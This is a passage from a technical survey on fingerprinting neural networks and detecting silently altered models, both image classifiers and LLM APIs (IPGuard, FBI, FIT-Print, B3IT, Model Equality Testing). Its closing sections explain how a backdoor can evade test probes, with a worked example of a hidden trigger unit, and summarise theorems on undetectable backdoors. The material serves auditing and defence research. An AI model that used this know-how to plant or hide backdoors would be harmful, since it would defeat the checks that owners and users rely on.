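On CIFAR-10, any IPGuard match-rate threshold from 10% to 71% would have distinguished all 15 copies from all 80 independent classifiers. The copy with 7 of every 16 filters removed had the lowest match rate among the copies. On ImageNet, the copies matched the original network on at least 90% of the probes, while the independent networks matched it on at most 1%.

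Carlini-Wagner did as well as IPGuard but took about 20 minutes to make each ImageNet probe, while IPGuard took 76 seconds. FGSM made all 100 ImageNet probes in 12 seconds.

Retrained networks have low rates even though Hwang and colleagues found that two networks trained with the same recipe fail together on about two thirds of PGD images. IPGuard's test is stricter than a shared failure because the suspect must give the probe the label $j$. In the best settings, $j$ was the class that the reference network ranked least likely for the starting image. The search for a probe also stops soon after the probe crosses the boundary.

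These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Cao and colleagues chose $k$, and the other methods' settings, to give the best ARUC on the same networks they used for the reported results. Their ImageNet tests included no retrained networks with the same architecture, which should be the hardest to distinguish from copies. They also left out copies made by training a new network on the original's outputs.

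### Why FGSM fails here and works against tampering

The two forms of FGSM failed on CIFAR-10 for opposite reasons. Iterated FGSM moved in steps of 1/255 and stopped at the first success, so its probes lay just past the boundary. Independent networks almost never matched on these probes, but the most heavily pruned copy matched on only 9%. With ordinary FGSM, the copies matched on most probes, but one independent VGG16 matched on 78%, a higher rate than two of the copies, so no threshold could separate copies from independent networks.

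On ImageNet, FGSM probes missed some copies and matched an independent network too often. Two copies with pruned filters matched the original on at most 1% of the probes, while an independent VGG16 matched on 32%. A likely reason is that Cao and colleagues used one step size for all images, which leaves probes at very different distances from the boundary. Some probes probably never changed label, and any accurate network would match on those.

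These results are consistent with the good results of small-$\varepsilon$ FGSM in detecting alterations, because that task requires probes that lose their labels on an altered copy. Iterated FGSM's 9% matching rate means that 91 of 100 probes exposed the pruning. IPGuard's probes would be poor at detecting alterations, because all 100 of them kept their labels on 11 of the 15 CIFAR-10 copies. An owner using them to check for tampering would have missed those alterations.

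FGSM might also produce better fingerprints if the owner chose a step size for each image. After finding the crossing point by bisection, the owner could continue along the same line until the margin reached $k$. That takes one gradient and a dozen or two forward passes. Cao and colleagues didn't test this method. It may still fall short of IPGuard, which recomputes the gradient as it goes and can reach an unlikely class that a single FGSM direction misses.

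### Unmodified images as fingerprints

Owners may not need to make probes at all. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, use ordinary photographs. For each one they record whether the reference network's label is right ($Y = 1$) or wrong ($Y = 0$), and do the same for the suspect network ($Z$). They then compute the distance

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Y, Z)}{\min\{H(Y), H(Z)\}}.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied one network's record is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much information the two records share. The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for unrelated ones.

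Photographs that every network labels correctly cannot help tell networks apart, so the choice of photographs matters. Maho and colleagues got good results with a mixture of 30% that the reference network labels correctly and 70% that it mislabels. The method fails if the reference network mislabels every photograph, because $Y$ is then always 0 and has no entropy. Photographs on which many known networks disagree most worked best, but finding them requires a collection of networks.

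They tested this on 35 ImageNet networks and 1,046 altered versions, far more than in earlier work. The threshold came from the distances between unrelated networks, so that 5% of those comparisons gave a false alarm. Some of the alterations left the weights alone and changed the input instead, for example by reducing the number of colour levels in every image before classifying it. The table shows the share of copies detected with 100 queries:

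| Alteration | IPGuard | 30/70 mixture | Photographs with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 92.3% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Setting small weights to zero, all layers | 72.7% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 100% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| Fewer colour levels | 9.2% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Averaging over noisy copies of the input | 26.1% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
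| All alterations tested | 66.9% | 91.1% | 95.2% |

This comparison puts IPGuard at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. Maho and colleagues replaced its search with a faster attack designed to find small changes, which may have left the probes too close to the boundary. That could explain why the probes failed here after all layers were fine-tuned, when every original IPGuard probe still worked after such fine-tuning on ImageNet.

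The results for colour levels are more worrying because rounding the colours can remove the small changes that make a probe, and a thief can do this without any training. Ordinary photographs also contain nothing unusual for a dishonest provider to recognise. Their main limitation is that the reference network has to make mistakes, so the method doesn't work for a nearly perfect classifier.

An even simpler version does about as well. In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (QuRD), a comparison of fingerprinting methods, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) send the suspect only images that the reference network misclassifies and count how often the suspect gives the same wrong label. This works because separately trained networks disagree most on the images they misclassify. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained with one recipe, a retrained network would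 match on about 46 of 100 misclassified images, while an exact copy would match on all 100.

Godinot and colleagues also guarantee that one misclassified image will distinguish two different networks with probability at least $(\delta - e')/e$, where $\delta$ is the networks' disagreement rate on ordinary images, and $e$ and $e'$ are the error rates of the reference and suspect networks. For those CIFAR-10 networks, $\delta$ is smaller than $e'$, so the bound is negative and uninformative, and the support for the method is empirical.

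### Copies made by extraction

A network trained to imitate another's answers has new weights and its own boundary, so it may not match the original in the narrow region where fingerprint probes lie. Godinot and colleagues compared several methods on existing collections of copied and unrelated networks, using 100 queries and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. SAC, one of the methods in the table, compares networks by how similar each one's outputs are to each other across a set of images, in this case misclassified ones.

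| How the thief made the copy | IPGuard | Random images | SAC | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 94% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| Extraction from class probabilities | 64% | 46% | 81% | 78% |
| Extraction from labels | 12% | 7% | 59% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels, adversarial version | 2% | 6% | 100% | 92% |

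IPGuard recognises stolen weights as well as any other method, and it works slightly better than testing with misclassified images when the stolen network has been pruned. It detects 12% of copies trained on the original's output labels, while flagging networks at random would catch 5%. These copies reproduce the original's mistakes more reliably than the exact position of its boundary, perhaps because they are trained on its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

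Combining the two approaches can also help. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from misclassified images, its detection rate on one benchmark rose by 10 percentage points. They warn that these benchmarks are too easy, because almost any method solves the tasks in the first two rows and the unrelated networks are often very different from the originals.

Other methods train fingerprints on examples of copies and independent networks. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each probe together with a small verifier, which takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs and applies a sigmoid to give a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for the protected network and its variants and towards 0 for independent networks. The owner averages the scores from all the probes and compares the result with a threshold.

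An earlier learned method, MetaV, trains one large verifier on all the probes together and needs many example networks to avoid overfitting. LiteGuard trains a separate verifier for each probe. It also uses versions of the networks saved during training as additional examples, which requires no extra training.

In a test on CIFAR-100, each training set contained only one fully trained network. The copies had undergone pruning, several kinds of fine-tuning, or distillation, which trains a new network on the old one's outputs. Yang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random copy scores higher than a random independent network, so guessing gives 0.5:

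| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| LiteGuard | 0.936 |
| ADV-TRA (paths of adversarial examples) | 0.845 |
| Universal perturbations | 0.752 |
| IPGuard | 0.708 |
| MetaV | 0.676 |

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images it is added to. Fingerprints based on such a pattern describe the boundary around many images at once, which may be why they did slightly better than IPGuard's separate probes.

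In Cao and colleagues' experiments, every CIFAR-100 copy had matched more often than every independent network, for an AUC of 1. The drop to 0.708 suggests that IPGuard's success depends heavily on the kinds of copies in the test. LiteGuard also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the network's full output, while IPGuard uses only the label. An AUC of 0.936 doesn't show how many copies an owner would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

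### False alarms and false claims

A false-positive rate of 5% is high for an accusation of theft. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, of which 10 run a stolen copy. Even with the best photographs in Maho and colleagues' test, which caught 95.2% of copies, the owner would find 9 or 10 of the copies and also flag about 50 innocent services, so about five out of six accusations would be wrong. The owner would need to test many independent networks to show that a stricter threshold works. If none of 80 is flagged, as in the CIFAR-10 test of IPGuard, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 4%.

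False alarms can also be deliberate. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider a dishonest developer who registers a network and a fingerprint with a trusted third party, then claims to own networks that other people release later. Because the fingerprint was registered first, the developer only needs probes on which independent networks will match.

FGSM with its sign reversed provides such probes:

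$$x' = x - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The step of size $\gamma$ lowers the loss, which makes the image unusually easy to classify. Independent networks then give it the correct label with high confidence, and their outputs look alike. Shao and colleagues tried this on ModelDiff, which compares how a network's output changes between pairs of images. On a collection of dog-breed images, the average distance between the developer's network and independent ones fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The attack was weaker against another method, Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the average of 0.095 for real copies.

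A third party can reject easy images by accepting only probes that the registered network mislabels. The dishonest developer can then use adversarial examples that transfer to other networks, which earlier researchers had shown to work. It would be safer for the third party to run every fingerprint on independently trained networks before accepting it.

Shao and colleagues instead make the developer commit to a target, such as a 256-bit logo made of 16 by 16 black and white squares. The developer adjusts a set of images until the network's outputs on them, converted to bits by a fixed rule, reproduce the logo. A suspect network counts as a copy if it gets at most 31.6% of the bits wrong. This threshold comes from the same binomial formula as in frontier stitching, but with a probability limit of one in a billion instead of 5%. The main version of the method needs the network's class scores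 as well as its labels.

They tested four networks that classify flowers or dog breeds, with 48 copies and 144 comparisons between independent networks:

| Method | Pruned copies detected | Extracted copies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 50% | 30.6% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 50% | 4.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |
| FIT-Print | 100% | 100% | 0% |

IPGuard's 30.6% is a bad result, especially because many of the comparisons paired a flower classifier with a dog classifier. SAC detects every extracted copy, but it also flags two in five independent networks, so a positive result is weak evidence of copying.

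FIT-Print also resisted a developer who deliberately included independent networks when adjusting the images. The target makes cheating harder because the independent networks have to reproduce a particular pattern, not just agree with the developer's network on easy images.

The claim of one false alarm in a billion is harder to accept. It assumes that an independent network has a 1/2 chance of getting each bit right, regardless of which others it gets right. Independent networks did get about half the bits wrong in most settings (50% to 58%), but a network's errors on different bits may be correlated. The 144 comparisons produced no false alarms, which shows only that the rate is probably below about 2%.

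## Can language models be compared in the same way?

FGSM makes test images by changing every pixel slightly, but text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 tokens in Meta's Llama-3 models). A prompt can change only by swapping, adding or removing whole tokens.

### Why FGSM does not work directly on text

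A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, so FGSM can perturb the embedding. But the resulting vector is usually not the embedding of any token, so it can't be typed into a prompt.

Suppose embeddings had only two components, with "cat" at (0.2, 0.5) and its nearest neighbour, "dog", at (0.9, 0.1). A step of 0.1 might move "cat" to (0.3, 0.4). The nearest token is still "cat", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. The gradient's straight-line estimate may be badly wrong over a step long enough to reach "dog".

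A search can still use gradients to choose which tokens to try. If $g$ is the gradient at a token with embedding $e$, replacing that token with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly $g \cdot (e' - e)$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The search can then run the model on the most promising replacements, keep the best one and repeat. This takes far more computation than FGSM and also requires white-box access.

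*TRAP* (2024) uses gradients in this way to make a fingerprint. It starts with a prompt that asks for a random answer, such as a number, and searches for a suffix that makes the reference model give an answer chosen in advance. Other models should still answer more or less at random. If the possible answers run from 0 to 999, a model that answered purely at random would match once in a thousand tries on average.

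Multimodal language models accept images as well as text. With white-box access, FGSM can perturb an image's pixels as it does for an image classifier, using the model's next token in place of the class label.

### Tied prompts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice is a classification. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the scores determine which token comes next. A prompt after which two tokens tie for the highest score corresponds to a point on the decision boundary. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such a prompt a border input in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. By the margin inequality, these prompts are good probes for slight alterations to a model.

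Bisection cannot find prompts that give two tokens exactly the same score, because there is no midpoint between two prompts. Such ties would also be extremely rare if scores could be any real number. But many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two scores in that range that differ by less than 0.125 can round to the same value.

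### Temperature and the signal-to-noise ratio

Most services choose the next token at random, with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, that controls how random the choice is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, a single top token gets all the probability, while two tied top tokens get half each.

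Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues worked out how easily someone who sees only the chosen tokens can detect a small change in the weights. Suppose the weights move in some direction, and let $v_i$ be the rate at which the score of token $i$ rises as they do. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is then given by

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\left(\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\right).$$

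The part in brackets is the variance of $v_i$ when token $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$. It is zero if the scores of all tokens rise at the same rate, because their probabilities then stay the same. For small changes, the best possible test needs a number of samples inversely proportional to $\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

Their Theorem 3.3 describes what happens as the temperature tends to zero:

- If one token has the highest score, SNR tends to zero.
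- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR tends to infinity, unless the change in the weights moves all the tied scores at the same rate.

When a single top token leads by $\Delta$, the variance shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ as $\tau$ falls, which outweighs the growth of $1/\tau^2$. When the top tokens are tied, the variance settles at a positive value while $1/\tau^2$ keeps growing, unless the direction moves all the tied scores equally. A direction picked at random has probability zero of doing this. The model's last layer is enough to prove it, because it has a separate bias for each token, so some changes in the weights raise one tied score and leave the others alone.

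For example, take a model with only two tokens, A and B, and an alteration that raises A's score by 0.02. Here $v_A = 1$ and $v_B = 0$, so $\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p_A p_B / \tau^2$. The table compares a tied prompt with one where A already leads by 0.5:

| Temperature | Tied: chance of A, before and after | Tied: SNR² | Lead of 0.5: chance of A, before and after | Lead of 0.5: SNR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
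| 1 | 50%, 50.5% | 0.25 | 62.2%, 62.7% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 50%, 55.0% | 25 | 99.33%, 99.45% | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 50%, 88.1% | 2,500 | 100%, 100% | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

The tie hardly helps at a temperature of 1. Detecting the alteration from the tied prompt with 5% false alarms and 5% misses takes about 108,000 samples at that temperature, about 1,080 at 0.1 and about 11 at 0.01. The last figure is rough because the theory assumes many samples. The prompt with a lead of 0.5 is more sensitive at 0.1 than at 1, so a near tie can still be useful if the temperature isn't too low.

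### How B3IT works

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues turned this into a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It compares the model a service is running now with a reference model, which is whatever the service was running when monitoring began.

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows.
2. Keep the prompts that produce at least two different first tokens.
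3. Sample each of these prompts 50 times and store the results.
4. Later, sample each prompt a few more times and compare the new tokens with the stored ones.

Sending each prompt three times takes the fewest requests on average to find a tied prompt, unless more than 75% of the prompts are tied. If 1% of prompts are tied between two equally likely tokens, this takes only slightly fewer requests than sending each prompt twice, with an average of 399.3 instead of 400.

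In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one of the two sets of samples counts as a change. This version needs more than a few new samples per prompt, because if an unchanged model has two equally likely tokens, three samples will all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five such prompts and three samples for each, the test would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Ten samples per prompt would reduce this to about 1%.

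In their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. They averaged it over five prompts, with three new samples for each. For prompts that were evenly split between two tokens, this average is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every prompt now produces only one of its two tokens. An unchanged model still reaches 0.5 by chance about once in a thousand checks.

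### Results on altered models

B3IT was tested on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using TinyChange, a benchmark that creates altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, setting some of its weights to zero or adding random noise to them. The alterations range from barely detectable to drastic. The test prompts were mixed with other requests to imitate a busy server.

Of 20,000 short prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 (roughly 0.5% to 6%) were tied. One model, OLMo 2, began every answer with the same token, so its second token was used instead.

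With five prompts and three samples per prompt, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 for telling altered models from unaltered ones. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing, the next best method that uses only output tokens, had an AUC of 0.61. Its AUC reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

B3IT also detected very small changes, with an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

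### Results on commercial services

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues next looked for tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one tied prompt on 73% of the endpoints after trying up to 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after trying up to 2,000. Including endpoints that write out reasoning before answering raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the first token was not visible. The selection favoured cheap endpoints and excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these percentages may differ for expensive models.

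Tied prompts are mostly specific to a model. If a prompt was tied on one endpoint, its odds of being tied on another provider's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. When the second endpoint served a different model, the odds were only 1.07 times as high.

The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list of 93, the ones on which tied prompts had been found. Each was checked daily for 23 days. A change was counted if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for just as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

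The changelog of the provider Together AI confirms one of the eight changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. Replacing a whole model, as in the confirmed case, is much easier to detect than a step of fine-tuning. Nobody outside the companies knows how many changes took place, so the study can't show how many B3IT missed.

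The rule would also tend to miss faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A fault of that size would affect two or three of the 15 requests in each check and raise the average distance by at most about 0.16, usually too little to take it from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Numerical noise in serving

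At a temperature of exactly zero, a model picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. A perfectly repeatable computer with a fixed rule for breaking ties would then return the same token every time, and B3IT would find no tied prompts. B3IT probably finds them at this setting because real servers are not perfectly repeatable.

Servers process requests from several users in batches. The batch size can affect how the server rounds its calculations, which shifts the scores slightly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Rounding sometimes swapped the top two tokens, so the answers differed. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

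*MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size rarely changes an individual token, and that these changes happen when the top scores are nearly tied. Changes can still be common in long answers. If each token had a 0.4% chance of changing, more than half of all 200-token answers would contain a change. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to keep its top two scores further apart. This reduced the divergence between runs on a set of school maths problems from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Where tokens still changed, the median gap between the top two scores was 0.125, the same as the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32.

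Noise seems to have much of the effect that a low temperature has in the theorem. When two tokens are nearly tied, noise makes both appear, and a small change in the weights can then put one far enough ahead that the other stops appearing. But a change in the noise can also do this, so new graphics cards, new software or a busier server may change the token frequencies while the weights stay the same.

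Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do not try to separate these causes, because any lasting change may matter to users. Their approach is reasonable for someone who needs consistent answers, but an alarm is weak evidence that a provider has altered the model's weights. As with image classifiers, the tester first needs to measure how much an unaltered model varies. A customer usually can't make this measurement on the provider's machines. Checks at different times of day can show some of the normal variation, but not the effect of replacing the hardware.

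In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind. Their monitoring system, which uses ordinary prompts, flagged a change at the provider Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while no check of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, did.

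Temperature settings cause another problem. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, and they suspect that providers treat zero as a special case. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting replaced models, estimates the temperature from the responses. If a service ignored a request for a low temperature, many prompts would seem tied, but those prompts would be less sensitive to changes in the model.

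### Using log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. These numbers change slightly whenever the scores do, so a tester doesn't need a tied prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They repeat this several times, average each token's log-probability and compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether the difference is more than noise, they repeatedly shuffle the responses between the two periods and recalculate the difference.

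On five models from an earlier version of TinyChange, this had an AUC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. B3IT, which Chauvin calls "a bit more expensive" in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, costs about 16 times as much, though both amounts are small. But B3IT works on many more services, since only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach returned log-probabilities.

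They also monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a provider's service for that model stays the same. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

### Using longer answers

A tied prompt tests only one token, usually the first. A provider could shorten its answers, for example, without affecting that token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages instead. They sample answers to the same prompts from two services and count the positions where two answers have the same token. If pairs from the same service match more often than pairs from different services, the two services probably run different models.

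With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test detected compressed and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less sensitive to a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had released, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 of the endpoints differed.

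One objection to greedy decoding is that it checks only the most likely token, while users often sample from the whole distribution. B3IT has this limitation too. It can detect a tiny change in the weights but can't show how much typical answers have changed.

The cost comparison between B3IT and Model Equality Testing depends on the settings used for the latter. In the 2025 experiments, Model Equality Testing used a temperature of 1 and 50-token answers, and had an AUC of 0.670 at $146 a year. The 2026 comparison also tried a temperature of zero and other settings, and the method did better, with an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year. The models and alterations also differed between the two comparisons, but the 2026 figures are the fairer basis for the claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much.

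### Criticism and alternatives from 2026

Leshin and colleagues point out that B3IT needs new tied prompts for every endpoint and may need to replace them after each change, because they may no longer be tied. Their system uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints. In controlled tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compression at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each check takes 800 requests, while a B3IT check takes 15 once it has its prompts.

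*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) raises the different objection that tracking tied prompts can reveal a change from the starting point, but not which model the service was running at the start. B3IT therefore cannot detect a reseller that has used a cheaper model from the first day.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a reseller provides the same model as the official service by asking factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It keeps the questions that the official service answers consistently, including those it consistently gets wrong, and checks whether the reseller gives the same answers. This resembles the image fingerprints based on misclassified photographs. Across four models, the official service repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints,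 the method detected all 155 replacements by a model in the same price range or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

Fang and colleagues want their test to be unaffected by harmless differences in hardware and settings, and they criticise Model Equality Testing for detecting these differences. B3IT's sensitivity would be a drawback for the same purpose, just as probes that detect the slightest tampering with an image classifier make poor fingerprints. Fang and colleagues' questions also look like ordinary requests, while a provider could recognise B3IT's one-token prompts and keep the old model running just to answer them.

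Neither Leshin and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues ran B3IT. The B3IT results, the log-probability method and the TinyChange benchmark all come from overlapping groups of researchers, so an independent test on other models and alterations would be valuable.

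## Does agreement on every test input show that two networks are the same?

No finite set of test inputs can show that two networks agree on every possible input. But if a tester draws inputs at random from those the network will receive in use, agreement on all of them limits how often the networks can disagree. As with probes, $n$ independent draws all miss a disagreement rate of $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at

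$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If two networks disagreed on more than a fraction $3/n$ of inputs, they would agree on all $n$ test inputs less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 99% limit is $4.6/n$.

If two networks agree on all of 1,000 random images, the 95% upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is 0.3%. If they agree on all of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 disagreements per million images.

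Some compressed networks rarely disagree with the originals. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* that LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and its 8-bit version gave different labels to 5 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. At that rate, a test on 1,000 new images would have a 61% chance of revealing no difference. A ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and its 8-bit version disagreed on 62 of 10,000 images, so 1,000 new images would almost certainly reveal a difference.

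### What the limit covers

The limit holds only for the kind of input the tester sampled. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared eight networks with their quantised versions on ordinary test sets and on 42 shifted ones. The shifted sets included rotated or noisy images, animal photographs from different camera traps, and reviews from different websites. The original and quantised networks disagreed more often on shifted data, and artificial shifts raised the percentage of disagreements by up to 5.28%. A company that tests a compressed network on pictures from one set of cameras therefore can't apply the limit to pictures from another set.

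The test inputs also have to be new. Hu and colleagues retrained the original networks on inputs that had caused disagreements, then quantised the retrained networks. The total number of disagreements did not fall, because new ones appeared. A developer who removed the known disagreements and tested on the same inputs could therefore find none, even if the networks disagreed as often as before on other inputs.

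Agreement on FGSM probes puts no upper bound on how often two networks disagree on ordinary inputs, because the probes are not a random sample of those inputs. An altered network can match the reference network on every probe and still disagree with it on the original images used to make the probes. Suppose the altered network labels every 7 with a crossbar as a 9, and FGSM changes these images so that the reference network labels them 9 too. Both networks then label the probes 9, although they disagree on the originals. If 2% of the digits in use are crossed 7s, the networks disagree on one ordinary image in 50.

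If no score differs by more than $\delta$ on any ordinary input, then by the margin inequality the networks can disagree only on images with a margin of at most $2\delta$, and the owner can estimate how common those are. Results for quantised networks are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between the top two probabilities separated disagreements from other inputs better than the other measures of uncertainty they tried, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.97. But matching labels on a set of probes cannot establish $\delta$, because the scores may differ by much more on untested inputs.

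### Why a backdoor can escape the probes

A backdoor makes a network give an attacker's chosen label when an input carries a particular trigger. On other inputs, the altered network can match the reference network exactly.

For example, suppose an attacker adds one hidden ReLU unit to a digit classifier. Its input is the sum of the four corner pixels minus 3.9, and its output is multiplied by 200 and added to the score for the digit 3. In an ordinary MNIST image the corners are black, so the unit's output is zero and every score stays the same. If all four corners are white, the unit's output is 0.1 and the score for 3 rises by 20, which is usually enough to make 3 the highest-scoring digit.

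The reference network has no such unit, so FGSM computed on it would push all four corners towards white only by coincidence. Even then, a step of 0.25 would raise the sum of the corners only to 1, and the unit would stay off for any step up to 0.975. Moving the probes closer to the reference network's boundary would not help, because the two networks have identical scores there. The altered network's gradient does not reveal the unit either, because a ReLU unit passes back a gradient of zero while it is off.

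How often random patterns activate the unit depends on how their pixels are chosen. About one pattern in 240,000 activates it if each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, but one in 16 does if each pixel is randomly black or white, as in the GRID probes of *TamperNN*. An attacker can make this much rarer by requiring 20 pixels to match a particular black-and-white pattern, which only about one GRID probe in a million would do.

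Many real backdoors are easier to catch. In the tests described earlier, many GRID and IBSF probes changed label on backdoored networks, so those networks had evidently changed on many inputs without a trigger. Detecting them doesn't show that the same probes would catch a backdoor if the attacker deliberately kept the labels the same on all inputs without the trigger.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

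Such an attacker can make the trigger practically impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a small change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank wants to find out whether such a key exists.

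Their first theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose networks no efficient tester with black-box access can distinguish from honestly trained ones. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing examples of triggered inputs also doesn't help the tester make new ones, a property they call non-replicability.

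The theorem also implies that a tester who can query both the original network and the backdoored one cannot efficiently find a single input on which they differ, even if the tester can read the backdoored network's weights, as long as the key stays secret. FGSM would therefore fail, as would any other efficient method of choosing inputs. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal, so someone who inspects them may be able to see that the network contains something extra.

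The second theorem covers testers who inspect the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units whose incoming weights are random. A trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient tester can distinguish it from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

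This "undetectable backdoor" result does not cover ordinary deep networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these white-box backdoors can survive further training. Someone who sees a single triggered input together with its original can trigger the backdoor on other inputs. The tester in this theorem has no clean copy to compare against, but an owner who has kept the original weights can still detect that somebody has replaced them.

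### Replies to the theorem

One response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper suggests averaging a network's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises a backdoor if the change that triggers it is much smaller than the alterations, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

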